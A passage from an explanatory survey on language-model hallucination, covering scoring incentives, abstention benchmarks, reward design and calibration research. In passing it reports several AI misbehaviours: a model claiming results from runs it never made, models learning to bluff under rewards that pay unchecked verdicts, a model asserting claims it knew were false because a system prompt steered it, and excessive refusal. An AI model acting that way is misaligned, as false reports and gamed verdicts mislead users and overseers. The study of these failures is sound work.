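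The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of the model's output above it. Pretraining should keep this gap small, for much the same reason Nakkiran and colleagues gave. If the gap were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the training penalty. A small gap is a weaker condition than a low ECE because it concerns a single cut-off.

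Birthdays show how the bound works. For each person there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is about 0.005. If the model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements, at least 19% minus $\delta$ of the birthday statements it generates will be wrong.

A language model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model that never saw a date can only guess it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, while a less famous person's may appear only in an obituary. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear once, the model should be wrong on at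 least about 20% of birthdays. This share estimates how many birthdays are missing from the text, so the model may still be right about those that appear once.

With $s$ for that share and $N$ for the number of training examples, the bound for facts without a pattern is

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; s - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. It needs a lot of data before it has much force. With $s = 0.20$ and a million examples, the guaranteed error rate is only about 8%, again before subtracting $\delta$. With a hundred million it is about 18%.

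Other errors can disappear as models improve. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, spells the word out and correctly counts one D. Reasoning cannot supply a birthday that was not in the model's training data, though a web search might.

The proof also doesn't make false answers inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a fixed list of questions and answers, used a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. It would imitate the training text badly, so $\delta$ would be large. But only pretraining requires the model to match that text, and post-training can move the model away from it without making its confidence any less reliable.

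### The arithmetic of a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero. For example, a guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. A model asked for 1,000 birthdays it doesn't know would earn two or three points on average by guessing, and none by saying it doesn't know.

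Taking $\lambda$ points off for each wrong answer changes this. Answering now earns

$$p - \lambda(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make answering worthwhile above a chosen confidence $t$ and nowhere else, set $\lambda/(1+\lambda) = t$ and solve:

$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points (the preprint mistakenly prints 2). At 60% confidence, the expected score from answering is then $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$ points, so the model should abstain.

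| Chance of being right | No penalty ($t = 0$) | Penalty 1 ($t = 0.5$) | Penalty 3 ($t = 0.75$) | Penalty 9 ($t = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The American SAT once used penalties like these, and so have some Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the confidence threshold and the penalty in the question itself, for example "answer only if you are more than 75% confident". If the threshold is hidden, the ranking of models depends on which penalty the examiner picked, and no model can be best under all of them unless it is always right. A single model can adapt to each threshold when the prompt states it. They further recommend putting these thresholds into the tests that developers already compete on, because an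 extra hallucination test has little influence beside a long list of accuracy scores.

The paper calls the resulting skill *behavioral calibration*. At each confidence threshold, the model gives the most useful answer that it is at least that confident in, and abstains if it has none. The model never has to state a probability, but anyone can infer its confidence by raising the threshold until it stops answering.

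In 2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, the graduate-level science test GPQA, and SWE-bench, where a model must repair real software so that it passes tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade open-ended answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an abstention could score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Several of the others also use language models as graders, which may occasionally mark a convincing wrong answer as correct.

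OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, shows how much scoring only correct answers can hide. It compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows below follow from the post's figures.

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
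| Right, among questions it answered | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a one-point penalty, even the more careful model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, though nobody had told it about a penalty.

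The comparison illustrates the scoring problem well, but it doesn't show what caused the difference, because the two models come from different generations and may know different things. The comparison also counts somewhat against the theory that accuracy tests determine how models behave. OpenAI released a model that declined to answer half the questions and was two points less accurate, when the leading tests gave no credit for declining.

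### From test scores to training rewards

Benchmarks can encourage guessing indirectly, by influencing which versions of a model developers keep. A developer who keeps whichever version scores highest will, over many rounds, tend to keep versions that guess. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The indirect effect is plausible, but developers make these choices inside companies, and outsiders can't measure their effect.

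Right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing much more directly, because they apply the same scoring to every answer during training. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries each question several times, and the algorithm reinforces attempts that score above the group's average and discourages those below it. Suppose a right answer scores one and anything else scores zero. If one of eight attempts is right, five are wrong and two are "I don't know", the average is 0.125. The right answer is 0.875 above the average, and the abstentions are 0.125 below it, the same as the wrong answers. If all eight attempts are wrong or abstain, they all score zero and nothing changes. Training therefore discourages abstention whenever another attempt at the question succeeds, and never reinforces it. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, a co-author of the paper, criticizes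 post-training in general for penalizing "I don't know" as much as an error.

If this is right, training with such rewards should make models abstain less. The broadest test is *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), for which a team at Meta assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer and some rest on a false premise. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. The team also deleted information needed to solve ordinary mathematics and science questions. A language model judged whether each reply abstained, counting caveats and requests for clarification as well as a plain "I don't know". Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions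 on which a model abstained.

Across 20 models, recall ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a medical one. Size made almost no difference: Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the team compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary assistants they were built from. The reasoning models were better at reasoning problems, but their abstention was 24% worse on average, and it was worse even in mathematics and science, the domains they were trained for. They often made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

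That 24% drop is weaker evidence about the effect of right-or-wrong rewards than it seems, because neither model learned from such rewards directly. Developers made both by training an ordinary assistant to imitate reasoning written by another model, and the drop could come from habits in that reasoning.

In a smaller part of the study, Kirichenko and colleagues measured abstention after each stage of post-training in Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers published a version from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly raised abstention, although fine-tuning sharply lowered it on questions that lacked context. The final stage, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, lowered abstention. Results were similar at 8 and 70 billion parameters. The incentive argument predicts this pattern,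 but the evidence comes from only one model family.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found a larger effect with a narrower test. Standard reinforcement training could cut a model's refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. When they made unanswerable problems 10% of the training mix, the model largely recovered its ability to refuse and lost little accuracy on solvable ones. If every training problem has an answer, training never rewards the model for abstaining. The damage therefore comes from what the training rewards, and reasoning itself need not weaken abstention.

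Longer reasoning at the time of answering had a less consistent effect. When the Meta team let s1.1 reason for up to about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy rose, but it abstained as often as before on one set of mathematics problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The written reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but don't state this in their answers.

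All these tests use questions that nobody could answer from the information given. Kalai and colleagues' argument is mainly about questions that have answers the model hasn't learned. A model can detect that a dog's weight is missing by reading carefully, but to detect that a date is unfamiliar it needs some sense of its own memory. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, come closer to testing this second case. They invented more than 60,000 plausible terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", checked that none appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens, and asked 21 models about them. Larger models and reasoning models often abstained no better than small general-purpose ones, which agrees with the Meta results.

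But the incentive argument doesn't explain why their figures vary so much between models. Among models of broadly similar size, Llama 3.1 8B answered as if the invented concept were real in 7.3% of cases, Mistral 7B in 33.9% and Gemma 3 12B in 73.3%. Accuracy tests were the norm for every developer, so they can't account for a tenfold difference. Some of it reflects general caution, since the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. The rest presumably comes from post-training choices that developers made for other reasons, including how heavily their reward models penalized hedged answers.

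### When a false verdict pays

A more direct test of whether scoring causes bluffing is to change the scoring and retrain. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) did this with small models that judged whether a Python function was correct. A model could call the function buggy and give an input that makes it fail, which a program can check, or call the function correct, which tests can never fully confirm. The reward gave credit for a "correct" verdict without checking it, as a real reward does whenever its tests miss a bug.

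Before this training, one of the code models supplied a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts. If both verdicts earn one point, an honest attempt on a buggy function earns 0.735 points on average, while falsely calling the function correct always earns 1. This predicts that the model will learn to bluff unless a valid counterexample earns at least about 1.36 points, the break-even point at which both choices earn the same on average. Across seven sets of runs, including logic puzzles and mathematics, no run collapsed if honesty earned more than bluffing at the start. Runs well below the break-even point typically did collapse, which on code meant that the model called at least 80% of buggy functions correct. Some runs just below it did not collapse, because training improved the honest attempts fast enough for them to earn more than bluffing.

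Rewarding honest verdicts too heavily caused the opposite error. When an honest attempt earned three times as much reward as a bluff on average, both code models called about half of the correct functions buggy. The models had 3 to 4 billion parameters and the tasks were artificial, but the results show that changing the rewards can make the same model bluff more or less. Comparisons of finished products can't show this. A coding agent's training may create a similar incentive to bluff whenever it rewards the claim "the fix works" and the tests are too weak to detect a broken fix.

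### Training with a penalty for wrong answers

If rewarding only correct answers trains models to guess, penalizing wrong answers, as in the exam, should train them to abstain. Several recent methods give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for every question, regardless of difficulty. The harder problem is that models trained this way often fail to distinguish at all between questions they should answer and questions they should abstain on.

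*KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, on many questions every attempt is either wrong or an abstention. If errors are penalized, the abstentions always score above the average for that question, so the algorithm keeps reinforcing them, and the model starts to abstain on questions it could have answered. Models quickly came to abstain at the expense of accuracy, often on every question. Once a model always abstains, all its attempts at a question earn the same score, so it can learn nothing from the reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) develops a theory of such collapses and presents it as a caveat to the penalty scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend.

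Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics runs show the same effect when the rewards are varied. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was right on about 70% of the grade-school problems it answered. While answering scored better on average than abstaining, it kept answering. When the rewards favoured abstaining strongly enough, it came to abstain on at least 80% of the problems, so it must have skipped many that it could solve. The ideal response to those rewards would have been to answer the easy problems and skip the rest, but the model seems to have responded mostly to its average success rate.

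Models respond differently to the same reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. As the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3, Granite 3.3 2B went from never abstaining to always abstaining. At 0.3, Qwen3 4B abstained on 41% of questions, and its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of the total, though it also gave fewer right answers. The method failed on open-ended questions because the models hardly ever said "I don't know" to begin with, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model sometimes produces.

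The collapse is avoidable. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) have the model try each training question 16 times. They reward "I don't know" if all 16 attempts fail and penalize it otherwise. They also train the model to assess its reasoning before it commits to an answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained only on the self-assessment answered everything and got 51.2% right. With the full method, it answered 83.5% of the problems and got 50.9% of the full set right, so wrong answers fell from 48.8% to 32.6% while correct answers barely changed. Still, the rule penalizes abstention even when the model gets a question right only once in 16 tries, or about 6% of the time. That suits someone who wants every possible right answer, but it is far below a 75% threshold.

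### Who should set the threshold, and who can use it

Many users want every possible right answer. A programmer with thorough tests may be glad of ten attempted fixes that each have a 30% chance of working, because the tests will reject the failures. Someone asking about a drug dose has no such tests to catch a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of a wrong answer, and that this harm varies too much between users for a benchmark to capture. With a stated threshold, the programmer can still set $t = 0$ and ask for a best guess, whereas right-or-wrong scoring applies that preference to everyone.

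A model that doesn't know an answer also usually has options other than guessing or abstaining. It might not know the date of Kalai's birthday but still be 75% sure that it falls in autumn, and could say so. The scoring rule doesn't allow for partial answers like this unless the grader accepts them, and the paper acknowledges that its three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete.

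The more serious limit is that a threshold helps only a model that can estimate its own chances of being right. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) gives the same rule for when to answer, but notes that a model's uncertainty may not match its true probability of being right. For example, suppose the four coding agents compared earlier, each with 70 working fixes out of 100, face a threshold of 75%, submit only the fixes they rate above it, and lose 3 points for each one that fails.

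The agent that reports 90% on everything submits all 100 fixes and scores $70 - 3 \times 30 = -20$. The agent with inflated confidence does the same, although it ranks its fixes well. The perfectly calibrated agent that reports 70% on everything submits nothing and scores 0. The agent that sorts its fixes and reports accurate numbers submits 60, of which 54 work, and gets the only positive score, $54 - 3 \times 6 = 36$. With no penalty, the same submissions would have scored 70 for each of the first two agents and 54 for the sorting agent.

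## What deployed models do when they do not know

Developers have written down what they want a model to do when it does not know something. Anthropic trains its Claude models towards the values in a published document it calls a constitution. In its April 2026 assessment of one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counted calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of that assessment, describes the requirement as "expressing appropriate uncertainty; not guessing when confidence is low". OpenAI has a rulebook called the Model Spec, and its researchers co-wrote the paper that recommends telling models to answer only when their confidence is above a stated level.

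Testers check whether deployed models behave this way by asking a model questions whose answers it hasn't learned, or couldn't have learned, and counting how often it answers anyway. The counts differ greatly between developers, and also for a single model depending on why it lacks the answer.

### Three measures from one test

Much of the recent evidence on leading models comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The test is closed-book, so the model has no web search or documents and must answer from memory or decline. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or an abstention. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 private questions with open answers, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

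Write $R$, $W$ and $A$ for the numbers of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions per 100 questions. The *net score* is $R - W$. This is the scoring rule with a penalty of one point, so answering pays on average when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The *hallucination rate* leaves out the questions the model got right and gives the share of the rest that it answered wrongly instead of declining:

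$$H = \frac{W}{W + A}$$

Three invented models show how far these measures can come apart.

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 17% |
| Guesser | 65 | 25 | 10 | 40 | 71% | 28% |
| Expert that never declines | 95 | 5 | 0 | 90 | 100% | 5% |

The first two models have the same net score and could even have the same knowledge. If the cautious model answered 30 of the questions it had declined and got half of them right, its results would be identical to the guesser's. Its net score would stay the same, because the 15 extra right answers would cancel the 15 extra wrong ones, but its hallucination rate would rise from 20% to 71%.

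The expert has the worst possible hallucination rate but the most reliable answers. A user who wants to know how far to trust an answer needs the last column. The hallucination rate measures only what the model does when it has no correct answer to give. People often misread it as the share of all answers that are false, which for the expert overstates that share by a factor of 20.

Artificial Analysis also includes both measures in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking of models. In the version introduced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026), accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index. Another 5% comes from the share of questions the model declined to answer, out of those it did not answer correctly. This is a real change from the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025.

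Under these weights, many guesses lower a model's score. A model with 50 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 25 abstentions earns $0.10 \times 50 + 0.05 \times 50 = 7.5$ index points from this test. If it answers ten of the questions it had declined and gets five right, its accuracy rises to 55%, but its hallucination rate goes from 50% to 67%, and the total falls to about 7.2 points. It would need at least eight right answers out of the ten to gain points. But the credit for a low hallucination rate makes up only a twentieth of the index, and the other eight evaluations score finished tasks or correct answers. HLE-Diamond, the index's exam of hard academic questions, scores only whether the answer is right.

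### How often leading models guess

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, gives results from the public part of an earlier AA-Omniscience set, which covers 41 topics. The two products are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1. Its net score was 0.57 points per question, which was slightly below Mythos 5, though within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model.

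A model could earn a net score of 57 by answering 57 of 100 questions correctly and declining the other 43. Mythos 5.1 earned that score while declining only about 2% of the questions, which implies that it got 77 or 78 of every 100 right and 20 or 21 wrong. It therefore gave wrong answers to about nine in ten of the questions it did not get right, instead of declining them.

Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. The net score barely moved, so the two increases must have been about equal. If the models knew the same facts, the additional answers were right about half the time. If Mythos 5.1 knew more, some of the extra right answers came from that knowledge, and its additional guesses were right less often than that. At a 50% confidence threshold, guesses that are right half the time are harmless on average. For a user who wants an answer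 only at 75% confidence, each pair of one right and one wrong answer lowers the score by two points.

An earlier Anthropic model also combined high knowledge with frequent guessing. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in both accuracy and net score, but 15th when Artificial Analysis ranked models by how rarely they guessed. OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar profile. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that, on version 1.1, it was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy and had a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest effort setting. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%.

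These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's figure. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis removed the public questions and those that had become too easy for models, added new ones, and revised others that were ambiguous or wrong. A model that gets 77% right on the old public questions may do much worse on the new set and may also decline to answer more often.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is the main exception. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that figure second-hand, from Artificial Analysis' data on version 1.1, and adds that no other model with at least 45% of answers right had a lower rate. The article presents the figure as the rate on factual questions in general, the misreading described above. If Gemini 4 Carbon answers 45 of 100 questions correctly, a 4.2% rate means that of the other 55, it gets two or three wrong and declines about 53.

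If the figure is right, at least 95% of the answers Gemini 4 Carbon gives are correct. A model that declined questions at random could reach 95% only if it could answer 95% of all the questions correctly, which is very unlikely on a test where a score of 45% is high enough to stand out. So Gemini 4 Carbon must be able to separate, with some accuracy, the questions it can answer from those it can't.

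If GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon each got half the questions right, Astra would give about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions and Gemini about two. Yet their overall scores on the Intelligence Index are close, at about 62 points for Astra and 60 for Gemini. The index gives credit for not guessing, which adds nearly three points more to Gemini's score than to Astra's. Without that credit, Astra would lead by about five points. Gemini would still be a strong model, which shows that a developer can build a capable model that rarely guesses.

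Newer models from both Anthropic and OpenAI answer more questions correctly, but they don't reliably guess less when they lack the answer. Their hallucination rates follow no common trend and vary within companies as well as between them. On SimpleQA, the same calculation gives rates of 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, the two small OpenAI models compared earlier. SimpleQA uses different questions, so these figures don't show whether OpenAI's models got better or worse between then and Astra. But differences this large suggest that the rate depends heavily on choices in post-training, including some that developers may have made without thinking about abstention.

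All these results come from models without tools, while people mostly use the leading models with web search or access to their own files. A model that guesses a date in a closed-book test might look it up in practice, so Astra's 59% hallucination rate doesn't mean that it misinforms users that often. But search only helps if the model uses it, and a model that is too sure of its first guess may not look it up.

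### Questions about things that do not exist

The questions in AA-Omniscience have answers that some models know, but Jung and Gonen tested models on invented concepts, for which any explanation is made up. The results differed widely between models, and the form of the question mattered almost as much as the choice of model.

Jung and Gonen made up terms by splicing real words together, and made up names by joining a common pattern to a rarer phrase, as in "Battle for Wagner". They then asked models about each one in several ways. Some questions left open whether it existed ("Is there anything called X?"), and others assumed that it did ("When was X first introduced?").

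Across six widely used open models, answers treated a nonexistent concept as real in 16.2% of cases when the model was asked outright whether it existed, and in 33.4% when the model was asked what it meant. On a smaller set of terms, models struggled more with questions about where the name came from, what the concept was good for, and what it most resembled. Models that often denied a concept existed when asked directly would still describe it when the question presumed it was real.

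In those cases, the model can judge correctly, but only if someone asks it to, so "the model doesn't know what it doesn't know" is a poor diagnosis. The same thing could easily happen in agent work. If an engineer tells a coding agent to "turn on the strict option" in a library that has no such option, the request presumes that the option exists, much as "When was X first introduced?" presumes that X exists. An agent that first checks whether the option is there has an easier question to answer.

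The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between questions about meaning and questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen count any reply that doesn't abstain as a hallucination. One of their invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis", which combines a real drug with a real condition. A model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by the drug has interpreted two familiar words, which is less serious than inventing a date for a battle. Questions about dates and places leave almost no room for this kind of interpretation.

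The age and size of the models also limit the study. The six tested on the full set had between 7 and 12 billion parameters. The commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, are well behind today's leaders, and the results cannot show how Gemini 4 Carbon would perform.

### Facts that a model could not have

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, present EHQ-3000, a benchmark with 750 questions on each of four kinds of missing knowledge. Some questions ask about fabricated entities, some about events later than the model's training data, and some about facts so obscure that a model probably hasn't learned them. The rest supply a document and ask for something it leaves out, such as the closing date of a contract that doesn't mention one.

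Each reply gets one of four labels: abstention, hedged answer, unqualified right answer or unqualified wrong answer. The researchers calculate two scores from these labels. *Restraint* is the share of replies that abstain or hedge. *Hallucination resistance* is the share that are anything other than an unqualified wrong answer. If a model gives 55 abstentions, 15 hedged answers, 10 unqualified right answers and 20 unqualified wrong ones, its restraint is 0.70 and its hallucination resistance is 0.80. The difference between the two is always the share of unqualified right answers, as Şenol and colleagues point out, so the scores overlap heavily.

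This makes restraint an odd measure for the obscure facts, because a model that has learned one and states it plainly loses a point for a correct answer. Hallucination resistance doesn't penalize these correct answers.

For the third score, the researchers ask the model in a separate turn to state its confidence from 0 to 100, then compare that number with its accuracy on the answers it gave without qualification. The composite score, which is the average of all three, ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models.

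The models did almost perfectly on a control test in which the document contained the answer, so poor reading alone does not explain why some of them made up a value instead of reporting that it was missing.

The study also found that models with more restraint didn't reliably give better-calibrated confidence estimates, though with only 14 models it could have missed a moderate relationship. If the result holds, guessing and miscalibration are separate faults in practice as well as by definition, and choosing a model because it often says "I don't know" won't guarantee that it is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

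To keep the models comparable, the researchers turned off retrieval and rejected every reply that used hidden reasoning before the answer. People seldom deploy the leading agents that way. Reasoning might help a model notice that a contract has no closing date, or help it make up a plausible one, as happened with some of the reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested.

### Missing files and invented results

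Agents encounter missing documents more often than questions about obscure birthdays. An attachment fails to upload, a search returns nothing, or a tool cuts off the second half of a file. The agent can report the gap or continue as if it had seen the contents.

Anthropic tests for this in an automated audit. An AI investigator puts the model through about 4,100 simulated investigations, and an AI judge scores the transcripts. One measure, *input hallucination*, covers cases where the model invents or seriously misrepresents file contents, tool output, or what the user said earlier. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous Claude models.

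This same model became less willing to abstain on factual questions. Training can evidently reduce one kind of invention while another gets worse, so a claim that a new model "hallucinates less" needs to specify what it hallucinates less about. One weakness of the audit is that its judge was Mythos 5, an earlier model from the same company. Anthropic also cautions that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. They don't estimate how often a Claude model invents a file's contents for a real customer.

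A case from the same report shows that a model can invent a result even when it isn't ignorant of the truth. In a chat with no way to run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. It produced two candidate strategies and wrote that "in my runs" the second one won decisively, though it had run neither. When Anthropic used a method that translates a network's internal activity into sentences, the translation at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

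A user would probably read the sentence about the runs as a report of evidence, and so as a reason for high confidence. If the translation is accurate, the network had the information it needed to avoid the claim. The translation method can be wrong, however, and Anthropic chose the transcript from a set that its monitoring had already flagged, so the case can't show how often this happens. It shows why testers can't assume that every confident falsehood comes from a lack of knowledge. False claims that a task is finished raise the same problem on a larger scale.

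### Overconfidence without an answer key

Measuring expected calibration error requires many answers that can be marked right or wrong, and much of what people now ask of the leading models doesn't produce such answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's assessment of an exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on demanding research tasks in biology and related fields. Most participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic nevertheless judged the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", because it overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

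"Calibrated" has a looser meaning here than in the rest of the evidence, because the verdict rests on human judgment of the results and nobody compared stated probabilities with outcomes. Still, the complaint concerns the point where a researcher relies on the model most. A scientist can check a citation in a minute, but checking whether an idea is new may take days, and the model's assessment is useful mainly because it saves that time. A model that is good at literature review may still express the wrong level of confidence about what the review implies.

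### Asserting what the model holds to be false

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. This differs from the failures described so far, in which a model sounds certain about something it doesn't know or work it didn't do. The testers first establish what the model says it believes. They then pressure it through the user's messages or a *system prompt*, the instructions that a business gives a model before the conversation starts. The honesty rate is the share of cases in which the model doesn't contradict its stated belief.

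Mythos 5.1 kept to its belief in about 85% of 904 cases, compared with 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Opus 5. Over that many cases, the drop is too large to be noise. Anthropic traces it to system prompts that steered the model towards a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. Mythos 5.1 more often followed these prompts. In its written reasoning, it acknowledged that the claim was false but went along with it, partly on the grounds that the response would do little harm.

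How harmful this is depends on who reads the result. A game studio's request for a character who believes in alien architects is harmless, because players know they're in a game. The same text misleads a reader who can't see the system prompt, and most users can't. Better calibration wouldn't protect that reader. A model could accurately estimate the probability that the moon landing was real and still confidently write the opposite, because in these cases the instruction determines the tone. A low honesty rate on MASK is therefore not evidence that a model is poorly calibrated.

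### When declining is the mistake

A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a 0% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, make no errors on Jung and Gonen's invented concepts, and get full marks for restraint and hallucination resistance on EHQ-3000. Only the net score and the accuracy figure would show that it was useless.

Real models show a weaker form of this problem, since those that decline more questions about invented concepts also tend to decline more questions about real ones. Suppose one model declines 90% of questions about invented concepts and 10% of those about real but rare ones, while another declines 95% and 60% respectively. The second scores better on a test that uses only invented concepts, but the first would be much more useful to someone asking about a real rare disease.

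The same caution applies to comparisons between products. Voss reports a study by the marketing firm First Page Sage in which platforms that declined more often also hallucinated less overall. A reply that declines to answer can't contain a false answer, so this would happen even if the platforms declined at random.

Developers treat excess caution as a fault, but their published measures mostly concern what a model is willing to discuss and its tone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or add excessive caveats. Anthropic's audit counts unnecessary refusals against a model, as well as overly hedged answers on politically sensitive topics, and found Mythos 5.1 about level with other recent Claude models on uncooperative behaviour. A model that refuses to discuss a medicine because the subject seems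 dangerous has made a different mistake from one that knows the dose and says it doesn't. But warnings about danger and expressions of doubt can look similar in a reply, so training that removes the warnings could also remove some of the expressions of doubt. Reward models similarly give hedged answers lower scores whether or not the doubt is justified.

Directly measuring excess caution about facts would require running the same questions again with declining forbidden. If Gemini 4 Carbon declined 53 out of 100 questions and got five of those right when forced to answer, its abstentions would be well judged by almost any standard. If it got 25 right, it would be withholding a correct answer nearly half the time it declined, which is worthwhile only for users whom 28 more wrong answers would harm.

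## Whether a model can tell what it knows

Gemini 4 Carbon can apparently separate many of the questions it can answer from those it can't. But that doesn't show that it could give a user an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right, or that it would detect a gap in its knowledge of an unfamiliar subject.

"Knowing what it knows" can mean any of three abilities. A model may have an *internal signal*, a pattern in its computation that predicts whether its answer will be right. It may be able to put that signal into words. And it may have a general sense of where its knowledge ends that works even on subjects where nobody has trained or tested it. Researchers have good evidence of the internal signal, but they find that models put it into words badly. The general sense of limits is the most doubtful of the three.

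### Predicting whether the answer is there

Much of this research goes back to P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which Kadavath and colleagues defined in 2022. The model estimates it from the question alone, before proposing an answer.

The researchers had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, they put the question into the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know", so the best prediction for it was two thirds. They then added an output to the network that gives a number between 0 and 1, and trained the network to predict these labels.

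On new trivia questions, the largest model's estimates were well calibrated. They also changed with information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. The figure rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about Idaho's hall of fame preceded the question, although the training questions had come without articles.

The estimates were less reliable on other kinds of task. These are the AUROC figures for the largest model:

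| Test | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

After training on trivia alone, the model could distinguish questions it could answer from those it couldn't better than chance on every task, so part of what it learned was general. Its calibration carried over much less well. On story completion it gave low estimates throughout, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

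### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the network

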